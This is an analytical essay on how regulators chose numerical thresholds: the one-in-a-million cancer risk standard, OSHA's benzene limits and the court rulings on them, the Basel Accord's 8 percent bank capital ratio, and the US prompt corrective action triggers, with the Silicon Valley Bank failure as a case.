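By 1991, a one-in-a-million risk was a common target for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. Kathryn Kelly, a toxicology consultant, tried to find out where that level came from. In *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991), she describes searching the literature and telephoning federal agencies, congressional staff, environmental groups and two former heads of the EPA. Nobody she asked could document its origin. One person thought it was the chance of being hit by lightning, and another said officials had picked it because it seemed "doable".

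Kelly traced it to a 1961 paper by Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan of the National Cancer Institute. They were working out how many laboratory animals a researcher needs to show that a substance is safe, which required a definition of "safe". For the sake of discussion they used a cancer risk of 1 in 100 million, and Mantel later said of the figure, "We just pulled it out of a hat."

In 1973 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed the same figure for residues of cancer-causing animal drugs in meat. Its final rule in 1977 changed the figure to one in a million. The FDA had asked for public comment on the level but received only two comments on the proposed rules.

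The change was large in relative terms. If all 230 million Americans of the 1980s had faced a lifetime risk of 1 in 100 million, about two would have developed cancer as a result. At one in a million the figure is 230, or roughly three a year. (These are upper estimates, because the risk models lean towards caution.)

The FDA described a risk of one in a million as "essentially zero" and said it was not defining an acceptable level. Officials did not need to look further into risks below that number. Other agencies later treated it as a level that a cleaned-up site had to reach, so a trigger for closer study became something like a limit. In 1990, the EPA's rules for waste sites made one in a million a "point of departure" and generally accepted risks up to one in 10,000.

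An informal telephone survey can easily miss a document, but published papers and official notices record the number's history from 1961 to 1977. Kelly is less persuasive in arguing that the number is too strict. An arbitrary starting point doesn't show that a level is wrong, and she offers little evidence on the benefits of cleaning up sites. She also cites Travis and colleagues as finding that agencies in practice accept a risk of about 1 in 10,000. They found that level for risks to small groups, which is the relevant case for most waste sites, but found 1 in a million for risks to the whole country.

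### What the courts asked for

OSHA took its first limit for benzene, 10 parts per million, from a 1969 industry standard. In 1978 it cut the limit to 1 part per million because benzene causes leukaemia. It argued that science could not identify a safe level, so it chose the lowest level it considered feasible.

The Supreme Court struck down the cut in 1980, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. Justice Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, held that OSHA first had to show that long-term exposure at 10 parts per million more likely than not posed a significant risk. He did not demand an exact calculation. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of death was clearly not significant and that a reasonable person might well consider one in a thousand significant, which left OSHA to use its judgement across the millionfold range between them.

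OSHA then estimated the risk and restored the limit of 1 part per million in September 1987. The evidence had improved by then. Researchers had found four deaths from one type of leukaemia among Dow workers with an average exposure of 5.5 parts per million, compared with an expected 0.9. Castleman and Ziem report that Dow also withheld findings of chromosome damage below 10 parts per million during OSHA's hearings in 1977. Even so, the limit was the same as nine years earlier. The ruling made OSHA justify a level it had already chosen, much as the radiation committee had defended an existing limit by comparing it with safe industries.

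In 1989 OSHA tried to update hundreds of limits at once by adopting ACGIH's newer TLVs. A federal appeals court threw out the whole update in 1992, largely because OSHA had not shown a significant risk for each substance. Many of OSHA's limits still date from the 1968 list.

The Court was less strict about the exact number in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001). In 1997 the EPA had set an air quality standard for ozone of 0.08 parts per million. An appeals court objected that the EPA had no clear principle for stopping at 0.08, because the agency knew of no level below which ozone is harmless. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set the standard "requisite to protect the public health" with an adequate margin of safety, and the Court held that Congress did not also have to say how much harm is too much.

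The two rulings concern different laws and legal questions, but they are fairly consistent. OSHA had to prove that there was a problem worth regulating. Neither agency had to prove that its number was the only right one, which no agency could do when the risk curve has no step.

The Court also held in 2001 that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets air quality standards. An official who privately worries about cost therefore has a strong reason to present the compromise as a finding about health.

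### The science charade

Six years earlier, Wendy Wagner, a law professor, had described this temptation in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (Wagner, 1995). She argued that agencies exaggerate what science contributed to a standard to avoid answering for the policy choices in it. Following the physicist Alvin Weinberg, she called some questions "trans-scientific", meaning that they can be stated in scientific terms but scientists cannot answer them. A typical example is how many cancers a very low dose causes. An agency has to fill such gaps with assumptions. In one assessment of the solvent perchloroethylene, experts considered two options for each of three assumptions, and the resulting risk estimates differed by a factor of 35,000.

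The best-documented case is an earlier ozone standard, from 1979. The evidence was compatible with any limit from 0.08 to 0.25 parts per million. The EPA's head, Douglas Costle, picked 0.12, a compromise between health and the White House's concern for the economy. The EPA officially presented the number as a scientific conclusion, but Costle later admitted that it "was a value judgment".

Wagner did not think officials were always dishonest, since many hand the problem to agency scientists, who fill the gaps without noticing. But she argued that the law rewards the practice. Courts want a detailed technical justification for a standard, and then defer to the agency because the subject is technical. OSHA had been unusually frank about the limits of the evidence on benzene, and it lost in court. Technical language also keeps most of the public out of the consultation, and the industry and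 environmental groups that remain prefer to dispute the science too, because scientific arguments sound more authoritative than appeals to their own interests.

One result is delay, because scientists keep looking for answers that do not exist. By 1987 agencies had issued less than 15 percent of the standards for toxic substances that Congress wanted them to base on science. They issued about three times as many in the same time under laws that tied standards to available technology. Wagner proposed that agencies state which parts of a decision are science and which are policy, and that courts check whether they had done so accurately.

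The complaint had support across the political spectrum. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that thought regulators overstated risks, also objected to hiding the choice of a safety margin inside a scientific assessment.

The best reply came from James Conrad, a lawyer for the American Chemistry Council, an industry group. In *The Reverse Science Charade* (Conrad, 2003), he agreed that Wagner was often right but argued that the opposite abuse was equally common, with agencies and campaigners exaggerating the limits of science to keep cautious assumptions that better data might overturn. Wagner had written that science cannot decide whether a carcinogen has a safe threshold. Conrad answered that researchers were learning how particular chemicals cause cancer, and that computer models could increasingly replace the standard tenfold safety factor for differences between animals and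 people. On this view, the boundary between science and policy moves as research advances, and an agency that declares a question unanswerable may stop looking for the answer.

His general point is right, and his employer's interest in looser limits doesn't change that. But one of his main examples now looks weak. He expected studies of gene activity to help settle how harmful low doses of radiation are, but 23 years later the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still had no agreed alternative to the linear no-threshold model.

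Wagner shows clearly that the charade happens, but her examples come from the few rules that someone had studied in depth, so they can't show how common it is. Some legal scholars she cites think that demanding technical detail is good for agencies because it forces them to check their data and methods. An agency can do that and still be candid about the final choice, though being candid took some courage after the benzene case.

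### Evidence and feasibility

In these studies, evidence mostly decided whether an agency regulated a substance and roughly how strictly. Within the range the evidence left open, cost and existing practice usually had more influence than evidence on the exact number. The 132 cancer decisions support this most strongly, because cost separated the risks that agencies reduced from those they left alone. The TLV studies also support it, though they cannot fully separate what was safe from what was achievable.

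But the people who set limits often had a poor idea of what was achievable. In 1966 ACGIH planned to cut the vinyl chloride TLV from 500 parts per million to 50. Company representatives told Stokinger that their experience suggested 50 might be too low, and the committee eventually settled on 200. In 1974 the deaths of vinyl chloride workers from a rare liver cancer came to light, and OSHA imposed a limit of 1 part per million that year. The industry met the new limit and soon returned to growth.

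## The 8 percent bank capital ratio, 1981 to 1988

Before bank supervisors chose a minimum capital ratio, they knew from banks' accounts which banks would fail it, whereas officials who set limits on workplace chemicals often had to guess what factories could achieve. The supervisors' knowledge influenced the first numerical minimums in the United States, in 1981, and the international minimum of 8 percent in 1988.

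### What capital absorbs

A bank's capital is, roughly, what it owns minus what it owes. Suppose a bank owns loans and bonds worth $100 and owes its depositors $95. The other $5 is its capital, which belongs to the shareholders. If borrowers fail to repay $3, capital falls to $2 and the depositors lose nothing. If they fail to repay $7, the bank has only $93 to cover $95 of deposits. Depositors who suspect such a shortfall have good reason to withdraw their money at once, because the first in line are the most likely to get all of it back. This causes bank runs (Esho, Farag and Reynolds, 2025, *Bank regulation and supervision*).

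Depositors are safer when a bank has more capital, but its shareholders often prefer less. A bank that earns $1 a year on $100 of assets gives its shareholders a 20 percent return if they put in $5 and 10 percent if they put in $10. If the bank fails, they lose only what they put in, and deposit insurance or a government rescue may cover the remaining losses. Capital requirements also restrict growth. With a 5 percent minimum, a bank can hold up to $20 of assets for each dollar of capital, and with an 8 percent minimum it can hold up to $12.50.

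Banks can also borrow from investors who agree to be repaid only after the depositors. This subordinated debt protects depositors when a liquidator sells a failed bank's assets, but unlike shareholders' money, it does not absorb losses while the bank is open. Supervisors argued throughout the 1970s and 1980s about whether to count it as capital.

### One bank, two ratios

The simplest capital ratio divides a bank's capital by its total assets. The alternative divides capital by risk-weighted assets, the sum of the bank's assets after each is multiplied by a weight for its assumed riskiness. The table applies some of the weights that US regulators adopted in 1989 to an imaginary bank. *The History of Supervisory Expectations for Capital Adequacy* (Tufts and Moloney, 2022) lists these weights.

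| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount | Capital needed at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government bonds | $20 | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| State and city bonds | $10 | 20% | $2 | $0.16 |
| Home mortgages | $30 | 50% | $15 | $1.20 |
| Business loans | $40 | 100% | $40 | $3.20 |
| Total | $100 | | $57 | $4.56 |

If the bank has $5 of capital, its ratio to total assets is 5 percent and its ratio to risk-weighted assets is 8.8 percent. If it sells the government bonds and lends the $20 to businesses, the total-assets ratio stays at 5 percent, although the bank has become riskier. The risk-weighted ratio drops to 6.5 percent, which is below the minimum. If the bank instead keeps the bonds and guarantees $10 of a business customer's debts, the risk-weighted ratio falls to 7.5 percent. The total-assets ratio doesn't change, because a guarantee is not an asset.

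Risk weights therefore reflect some risks that the simple ratio leaves out, but someone has to choose the weights. Those of the 1980s were crude. A loan to the soundest company in the country had the same 100 percent weight as a loan to a company close to bankruptcy.

### The first American minimums

For decades after the 1930s, American supervisors mostly judged each bank's capital individually. Banks' average ratio of capital to total assets fell from 8.6 percent in 1962 to 5.3 percent in 1980, and large banks accounted for most of the decline in the 1970s. Two sizeable banks failed in 1973 and 1974, and critics said supervisors had been slow to notice the trouble. In 1980 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered banks, proposed a stricter definition of capital, but it backed down when the banks objected (Amrein 2024, *How Banking Crises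 Drive Capital Regulation*).

The OCC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued their first numerical minimums for bank capital at the end of 1981. "Primary" capital was mainly shareholders' money and reserves for bad loans, while "total" capital also included subordinated debt.

| Year | Banks covered | Primary capital (share of total assets) | Total capital (share of total assets) |
|---|---|---|---|
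| 1981 | Under $1 billion in assets | 6% | 6.5% |
| 1981 | $1 billion to $15 billion | 5% | 5.5% |
| 1981 | Multinational banks | No minimum | No minimum |
| 1983 | Multinational banks | 5% | |
| 1985 | All | 5.5% | 6% |

The two agencies set no minimum capital ratio for multinational banks, whose failure would have done the most damage. They said these banks were so complex that each needed its own analysis. Critics said the agencies had exempted them because they would not have met a minimum. The figures support the critics, since banks with more than $5 billion in assets had averaged a capital ratio of less than 5 percent since 1972. The agencies knew this and may have preferred to put pressure on the banks privately. If so, the pressure had some effect, because the multinational banks raised a good deal of primary capital after 1981.

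When regulators extended the 5 percent minimum to the 17 banks in 1983, 12 of them already met it. The average capital ratio for banks with more than $5 billion in assets was still below 5 percent that year, probably because it excluded the reserves for bad loans that counted as primary capital.

### Debt, a lawsuit and a law

The 1983 change resulted from a debt crisis abroad. In 1982 Mexico, Argentina and Brazil announced that they could not keep up their debt payments. The eight largest US banks had lent developing countries more than three times their own capital, so if a third of those loans had become worthless, the losses would have wiped out that capital.

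The banks needed the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to lend to these countries so that the countries could keep paying their debts. The IMF needed more money from its members, and the American share required a vote in Congress. In December 1982 the chairman of the House Banking Committee warned that an "international bailout for adventurous U.S. bankers" would be unpopular when millions were out of work. In the resulting deal, Congress approved the money for the IMF and the banks got stricter regulation (Blom 2011, *Banking on the public*).

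Neither the banks nor the Federal Reserve had wanted this. Paul Volcker, the Federal Reserve's chairman, warned that extra capital requirements would make it harder for American banks to compete with foreign ones. The supervisors offered a five-point plan without a formal capital standard, but the banks rejected that too.

In 1981 the OCC ordered the First National Bank of Bellaire, a small bank in Texas, to raise its capital to 7 percent of assets. The bank sued, and in 1983 a federal appeals court ruled in its favour because the OCC lacked substantial evidence that the bank was unsafe. A supervisor who wanted more capital had to show that the particular bank was in danger without it, but there is no ratio at which a bank suddenly becomes unsafe. OSHA had faced a similar problem over benzene.

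In November 1983, Congress passed the International Lending Supervision Act, which let each agency set minimum capital levels at its discretion. Agencies could treat any shortfall as an unsafe practice in itself, so they no longer had to prove danger bank by bank. The act also directed Volcker to encourage other countries to strengthen their banks' capital, which addressed the complaint about foreign competition.

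In 1985 the agencies used their new power to set a single pair of minimums, 5.5 percent for primary capital and 6 percent for total capital. Each is exactly halfway between the 1981 figures for small and regional banks. This looks like a compromise, though it may be a coincidence. The new minimums lowered the requirement for small banks.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) suggested raising the required ratio to 9 percent. Joe Selby, the acting head of the OCC, told a Senate committee in 1985 that this would probably not strengthen the banking system and might weaken it. The agencies had noticed large banks moving from safe assets into riskier ones and taking on more guarantees and similar commitments, none of which affected the ratio. In the early 1980s, large banks' ratios were rising, but their overall risk probably was too. The OCC wanted a ratio that accounted for risk.

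### From Washington and London to Basel

Since the 1950s, the Federal Reserve had used a formula that weighted bank assets by risk, and Britain and Switzerland had adopted versions by 1981. The difficulty was agreeing on one version. The Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and supervisors from the main industrial countries, had compared national rules soon after it was founded in 1974. Goodhart (2011), in *Capital adequacy and the Basel Accord of 1988*, notes that several continental countries had risk-weighted ratios while Britain and the United States had no formal ratio. Germany did not count subordinated debt as capital, while Luxembourg let it make up to 50 percent of capital.

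Volcker took the American request to Basel in 1984. He suggested a minimum of 5 percent of total assets, which US multinational banks already had to meet at home, and the central bank governors turned it down. Someone present later told the political scientist Ethan Kapstein that the committee had greeted Volcker's plans "with a yawn".

The Americans then negotiated with the Bank of England alone. London had more American banks than any other European city, and the Bank of England already used risk weights. In January 1987 the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve published the *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities*. Its stated main objective was to bring the supervisory policies of countries with major banking centres closer together.

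The paper acknowledged that its weights were rough. A loan to another bank had a weight of 25 percent if due within a year and 100 percent if due later, a cut-off the paper called "admittedly arbitrary". In a footnote, the OCC and FDIC disagreed with giving long-term government bonds a higher weight than short-term ones.

Many of these weights changed within two years, which makes a large difference to the imaginary bank above. Under the 1987 proposal, its government bonds would have had a weight of 25 percent (if they had more than a year to run), its state and city bonds 50 percent, and its mortgages 100 percent. Its risk-weighted assets would have been $80 instead of $57, and its ratio 6.3 percent instead of 8.8. An 8 percent minimum would have required $6.40 of capital under the 1987 weights, but only $4.56 under the later ones. The committee halved the weight on mortgages because they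 had caused very few losses in most countries. That was a reasonable argument, but the change shows that the 8 percent figure means little without the weights.

### What each country could count

Japan was the next target. In 1970 six of the world's ten largest banks were American, but by 1980 only two were, and Japanese banks were growing fast with much less capital. The US-UK agreement carried a barely hidden threat that banks from countries with different rules might lose access to New York and London. American officials also delayed licences for several Japanese banks. Japan's Ministry of Finance did not think its banks needed more capital, but it agreed to negotiate.

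Japanese banks owned large amounts of shares, which they recorded at the price they had paid. By the 1980s the shares were worth far more. Japan's rules let banks count 70 percent of this unrealised gain as capital. American and British banks could not do the same, and their supervisors objected. The three countries settled on 45 percent and reached an agreement by September 1987.

Suppose a Japanese bank had paid ¥100 billion for shares now worth ¥500 billion. It could count ¥180 billion of the ¥400 billion gain toward its capital. If share prices then halved, the gain would shrink to ¥150 billion and the amount it could count to ¥67.5 billion. The official explanation for the 55 percent discount was that share prices fluctuate and that a bank would owe tax if it sold. Both are good reasons for a discount, but they do not explain why it was 55 percent rather than 50 or 70. Counting 45 percent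 of the gains added enough capital to help Japanese banks reach the 8 percent ratio emerging in parallel talks in Basel.

The committee's other members now had to bargain over an agreement whose outline three countries had already fixed. The vice-president of the Swiss National Bank complained that this could damage international cooperation. Most of the remaining argument was about the definition of capital. The committee settled it by dividing capital into two tiers. Core capital, or tier 1, was shareholders' money and published reserves, and had to make up at least half of the total. Most of the items that only some countries accepted as capital went into tier 2.

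| Country | Its position or existing practice | The result in 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Count 70% of unrealised gains on shares | 45%, in tier 2 |
| Germany | A strict definition of capital | At least half of the total had to be core capital |
| France | Count reserves for bad loans | Tier 2, with a cap if members could not agree on a definition |
| Switzerland | Had counted hidden reserves since 1961 | Tier 2 |
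| United Kingdom | Regarded subordinated debt as comparable to shareholders' money | Tier 2, up to half the amount of core capital |
| United States | Count certain permanent preferred shares as core capital | Tier 1 |

The Basel Committee's December 1987 draft, *Proposals for international convergence of capital measurement and capital standards*, recorded that one unnamed country wanted to count only core capital. The final text says that this country, presumably Germany, would keep pressing its case.

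Changing what counts as capital can matter as much as changing the required ratio. When Switzerland first let banks count hidden reserves in 1961, its big banks went from having 84 percent of the capital they needed to 108 percent within a year. About half of that increase came from counting reserves they already had.

Commercial banks commented on the draft in early 1988, and the governors approved the final accord in July. The main change to the weights concerned foreign lending. Banks overwhelmingly preferred a system that favoured a defined group of countries, and the committee in effect chose the members of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. A loan to any OECD government could have a weight of zero, while a foreign-currency loan to any other government had a weight of 100 percent. OECD membership is a very rough proxy for whether a government will repay, and no country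 outside the OECD took part in the negotiations.

### Why 8 percent?

The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) sets the minimum at 8 percent "in the light of consultations and preliminary testing" and says that the level should lead to sound and consistent ratios over time. The paragraph that sets the minimum does not estimate how large a loss 8 percent would cover or how often a bank with that much capital might fail.

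Historians have partly explained the choice of 8 percent. Goodhart wrote that the number "emerged naturally", because the committee's analyses had shown that most banks already had between 7 and 10 percent. Alexis Drach found suggestions in the archives for a target of 10 percent in 1985 and 9 percent in 1987. Amrein, who reports both findings, adds that the committee's calculations showed French and Japanese banks falling short of the levels under discussion. British and American banks could reach them only by counting subordinated debt, while Swiss banks were in little danger of falling short.

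It is therefore well documented that the committee knew how much capital banks already held, considered higher figures, and settled on 8 percent. We can only infer that it lowered the target because too many banks would have fallen short of 10 or 9 percent. This is plausible because countries whose banks were short of capital took part in the decision. But the definitions of capital and the risk weights were also changing, so 10 percent in 1985 was not necessarily stricter than 8 percent in 1988.

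The 8 percent ratio may also have suited the Americans. Since 1985, US rules had required capital of 6 percent of total assets, which equals 8 percent of risk-weighted assets if those are three-quarters of the total. Nothing shows that the negotiators reasoned this way. For a bank with safer assets, the new rule required less capital than the US one. The imaginary bank with $5 of capital meets the 1988 international minimum but would have failed the 1985 US one. US regulators kept a minimum ratio of capital to total assets alongside the new rule, though they lowered it to 3 percent for the best-rated banks and 4 to 5 percent for most others.

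### Stability or competition

In the official account, the accord was mainly about safety. The Bank for International Settlements, where the committee meets, says in its *History of the Basel Committee* that the Latin American crisis increased members' worries about falling capital ratios, and they resolved to stop the decline. Their second aim was to remove unfair competition. Kapstein broadly agrees in his early studies, which treat the accord as supervisors' response to the risks of international banking.

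In 1998 the political scientists Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors gave a less flattering explanation. They argued that Congress had imposed a cost on American banks, and that the United States then used access to its market to force the same cost on their foreign competitors. The threats to Japanese banks fit this explanation well, as does the timing, because the push for an international rule began only after Congress had acted. But the United States did not get everything it wanted. Blom cites interviews from the 1990s that contradict the claim that it passed the cost on, and the Japanese were fairly content with how the rule treated their banks' shareholdings.

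The debt crisis explains why Congress wanted a minimum, and competition explains why the Americans wanted other countries to adopt it too, but neither explains the 8 percent level very well. If the committee had cared only about safety, it would have tried to estimate possible losses, and would probably have listened more to the Germans. Fair competition required only that everyone use the same number, which could have been 5 percent. The ratios that banks already had explain the level better. Amrein finds that new requirements in Britain, Switzerland and the United States across the twentieth century also usually stayed close to the existing average, and that regulators often exempted or did not punish the few banks that fell short.

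The accord still required some banks to raise their ratios, to 7.25 percent by the end of 1990 and 8 percent by the end of 1992. Banks below the minimum were not supposed to let their ratios fall in the meantime. The timing was bad for Japanese banks, because share prices in Tokyo more than halved between the end of 1989 and the final deadline. Nevertheless, the committee announced in September 1993 that all banks with substantial international business in its main member countries met the minimum.

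By 1993, when the accord required core capital of 4 percent of risk-weighted assets, 99 percent of nationally chartered American banks had more than 7.3 percent. Some of the improvement came from the weakest banks failing, since Tufts and Moloney count 581 failures of national banks from 1985 to 1993. A 1991 law also gave banks a new reason to stay well above the minimum, by requiring supervisors to act when a bank's capital fell below set levels.

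## Capital ratios that force action on weak banks, since 1991

The 1988 accord set minimum capital for banks but left each country to decide what to do about a bank that fell short. In the United States, supervisors mostly decided case by case until December 1991, when Congress created prompt corrective action, a system in which the bank and its supervisor must take specified steps as the bank's capital ratio falls, ending with closure. AI developers' capability thresholds have the same if-then form.

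### Why Congress limited supervisors' discretion

From 1980 to 1994, 1,617 American banks and 1,295 savings and loan institutions (which mainly made home loans) closed or needed financial help, at a cost of $197.6 billion. Supervisors had often given weak banks years to grow out of their problems. Deposit insurance made this delay expensive because it gives the owners of a nearly failed bank good reason to gamble. If a bank with $100 of assets, $99 of insured deposits and $1 of capital makes a bet with an even chance of gaining or losing $10, its shareholders gain $10 if the bet succeeds. If it fails, they lose only $1 and the insurance fund pays the other $9.

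GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half the cases, supervision had neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying problem. Supervisors had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with managers. GAO judged that they could and should have acted more forcefully in 37 cases, and found that banks were more likely to improve when supervisors used their strongest powers. But supervisors chose where to use those powers, so the banks that improved may have differed in other ways.

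GAO proposed "tripwires" that would force supervisors to act. The first would be triggered by unsafe practices at banks that still looked healthy, because by the time capital fell below the minimum, it was often too late. The Treasury proposed a scheme based on capital. Supervisors objected that tripwires would constrain their decisions, and doubted that anyone could put a number on the quality of a bank's management. The inspectors general who audit the FDIC (the deposit insurer), the Treasury and the Federal Reserve recount this history in *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011).

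Congress adopted parts of both proposals. It used capital for the mandatory triggers because, in the words of a Senate report, capital was "a strong, objective measure of an institution in trouble". In a companion section of the law, Congress told supervisors to write standards for other aspects of banking, including numerical standards for earnings and loan quality.

### Five categories

The table shows the ratios that supervisors adopted in 1992. A bank must meet all three to be in either of the top two categories.

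| Category | Total capital (share of risk-weighted assets) | Tier 1 capital (share of risk-weighted assets) | Tier 1 capital (share of total assets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more (3% for the best-rated banks) |
| Undercapitalized | Under 8% | Under 4% | Under 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Under 6% | Under 3% | Under 3% |
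| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | |

Tangible equity is roughly core capital minus assets such as goodwill, which are worth little when a bank fails. Congress required the lowest threshold to be at least 2 percent. The minimums of 8 and 4 percent of risk-weighted assets came from Basel. The next thresholds for total capital are 10 and 6 percent, each 2 points from the 8 percent minimum, so supervisors probably chose that spacing for convenience.

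A hypothetical bank has $100 million of assets, $75 million of risk-weighted assets and $8 million of capital, all of it tier 1. Its total capital ratio is 10.7 percent, so it is well capitalized and has no special duties. It then starts to lose money on business loans. Each $1 million of losses reduces its capital, its assets and its risk-weighted assets by $1 million.

After losses of $1 million, the ratio is 9.5 percent and the bank is adequately capitalized. It now needs the FDIC's permission to take deposits through brokers, a volatile source of money that weak banks have used to grow quickly.

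After losses of $2.5 million, the ratio is 7.6 percent and the bank is undercapitalized. It must stop paying dividends, and it needs approval to expand. It generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital, and the supervisor then generally has 60 days to decide on it. If another company controls the bank, that company must guarantee that the bank will follow the plan, and is liable for up to 5 percent of the bank's assets.

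After losses of $4 million, the ratio is 5.6 percent and the bank is significantly undercapitalized. The supervisor must take at least one action from a list that includes forcing the bank to sell new shares or merge, and dismissing its directors. Senior executives cannot receive bonuses without permission.

After losses of $6.2 million, the bank's tangible equity is 1.9 percent of total assets, which makes it critically undercapitalized. Under the U.S. Code, the supervisor must appoint a receiver to take over the bank within 90 days. The supervisor may take a different action only if the FDIC agrees and the supervisor documents why that action would be better, and it must reconsider the decision every 90 days. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized in the quarter that begins 270 days after it first became so, the supervisor must close it, with a narrow exception for solvent banks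 that are recovering.

The higher thresholds are therefore triggers, and the lowest is nearly a limit. Congress wanted supervisors to close a bank while it still had some capital to absorb its losses.

### The first crisis

No bank failed between June 2004 and January 2007, so the system saw little use. More than 300 failed from 2007 to 2010, and Congress asked for a review. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) identified every bank that fell into one of the bottom three categories between January 2006 and September 2010 and examined what had happened to each by the end of that period.

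| Outcome | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks | 223 |
| Dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund | 46 |
| Open and on neither list | 30 |
| Total | 569 |

Another 25 banks failed without first entering any of those categories. All 270 failures in the table cost the insurance fund money, with a median loss of 27.7 percent of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1 percent for the other 25. After adjusting for the banks' finances before they failed, GAO estimated that the system had reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GAO could also have missed a modest benefit because the comparison group was so small. Since the same law covered all these banks, the comparison cannot show what would have happened without it.

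Banks closed with reported capital of about 2 percent of their assets still cost the fund more than a quarter of those assets, because their accounts were wrong. The inspectors general looked at 190 failed banks and found that independent advisers had valued their assets at a median of 36 percent less than the banks' books did. A bank that reports $100 of assets and owes $98 is $34 short if the assets sell for $64. Some of this discount reflects low prices during the crisis, but banks had also been slow to set money aside for bad loans, often waiting until examiners insisted. Between 2008 and November 2010, half of the worst-rated banks under FDIC supervision had to make material corrections to their accounts.

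Capital is a lagging indicator because loans usually go bad well before the losses reduce a bank's reported capital. Other signs of trouble appeared much earlier.

| Event | Median days before failure |
|---|---|
| Supervisors put the bank on a watch or review list | 631 |
| Examiners rated at least one aspect of the bank 3 (1 is best, 5 is worst) | 459 |
| Examiners rated the whole bank 4 or 5 | 275 |
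| The bank became undercapitalized | 107 |

The first two figures come from GAO and cover only the failed banks that received such a warning. The last two come from 120 of the reviews that inspectors general must write after a costly bank failure.

A capital trigger can save a bank only if the bank has enough time left to respond. A bank has 45 days to write a capital plan, and regulators have 60 days to consider it. If both took the full time, the median failed bank would have had about two days to carry out its plan. Of 108 failed banks that had become undercapitalized, 20 had no time at all because they dropped straight from one of the top two capital categories to the lowest.

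Supervisors could have used their ordinary powers sooner, but among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no enforcement action until their last 180 days. Among later failures, the share fell to about 22 percent. Examiners often said that a bank's earnings and capital had made it look strong, which limited what they could do about its risks. A high capital ratio can therefore delay action even when supervisors are free to ignore it.

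### What the system achieved

The best evidence for the system is that supervisors stopped keeping hopeless banks open. Between January 2006 and March 2010, 117 banks became critically undercapitalized. Supervisors closed 105 of them within 90 days and the rest within 129 days. One quarter before failure, the banks that failed in this crisis had median equity of 1.76 percent of assets, compared with minus 1.03 percent for banks that failed between 1980 and 1994. This suggests that the rules shortened delays, although banks that decline faster also tend to have more capital left at that point.

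Bank failures from 2006 to 2010 cost the deposit insurance fund about 25 percent of the failed banks' assets, up from about 21 percent between 1980 and 1994. The FDIC cautioned that the newer figures were early estimates, and the economic decline was also much more sudden than in the 1980s.

FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay above the triggers. If so, much of the benefit occurs at banks that never cross a trigger, so a study of banks that did cross one will largely miss it. The officials also said that the 90-day rule gives buyers time to inspect a failing bank and so leads to higher bids. State supervisors, who are often under pressure to spare a local bank, can cite a federal requirement when they act. The head of the OCC gave the system some credit for the years without failures before 2007, but the strong economy is probably a better explanation.

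All four federal supervisors said the system was not designed for a downturn as steep as that of 2008. GAO replied that such periods are the system's most important test, which seems right because banks rarely need rescuing in good years.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served mostly technology companies. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reports that SVB's assets grew by 198 percent from 2019 to 2021, compared with a median of 33 percent for 19 similar banks. According to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), SVB put much of the new money into long-term securities while interest rates were low, then removed its protection against rising rates.

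When interest rates rise, existing bonds lose value. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent a year is worth about $80 per $100 once new bonds pay 4 percent. But a bank that intends to hold the bond until it matures can still report it at roughly what it paid, so the loss doesn't reduce its reported capital. Kupiec (2023), a scholar of bank regulation, told the Senate that SVB was probably insolvent at market prices by early March 2023.

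In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) disclosed a loss of $1.8 billion, and depositors tried to withdraw more than $42 billion in a day, Banking Dive reported. Supervisors closed the bank on 10 March. The FDIC first estimated that the failure would cost the insurance fund $20 billion. By then the minimum tier 1 capital ratio for a well-capitalized bank had risen from 6 to 8 percent of risk-weighted assets, and SVB was still above it, according to FinRegRag's *Why Risk-Weighted Capital Regulation Misleads*, a blog post by critics of risk weights. The bank therefore went from the top category to closure without triggering any of the mandatory steps in between.

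Supervisors had known about problems at the bank since 2018. They downgraded it in June 2022 and began work on an enforcement action that August, but had not finished when the bank failed seven months later, according to Reg Report's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023). Kupiec correctly argued that supervisors already had ample powers, but no ratio required them to use those powers by a particular date.

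### Earlier warnings

A trigger based on an indicator that worsens before capital does would give regulators more time to act. GAO's 2011 review tested several such indicators with a statistical model of bank failure. At the end of 2007, nonperforming loans (mostly loans on which borrowers had fallen behind) were 3.2 percent of assets at banks that later failed and 1.0 percent at healthy banks. In early 2008, the model put the average chance of failure within a year at about 20 percent for the banks that failed without ever becoming undercapitalized, and at 3 percent for healthy banks.

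That is a useful warning, but if the estimate is accurate, four out of five banks with a 20 percent risk will survive the year. Supervisors who restricted all of them would burden four survivors for each failure they anticipated. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed failure.

A leading indicator that works in one crisis can also fail in the next. In GAO's model, large securities holdings counted as a sign of safety because a bank can usually sell them quickly, but SVB failed largely because of its securities. Rapid growth would have been a better warning for SVB, and in 2011 the inspectors general had called growth a clear candidate for a numerical standard.

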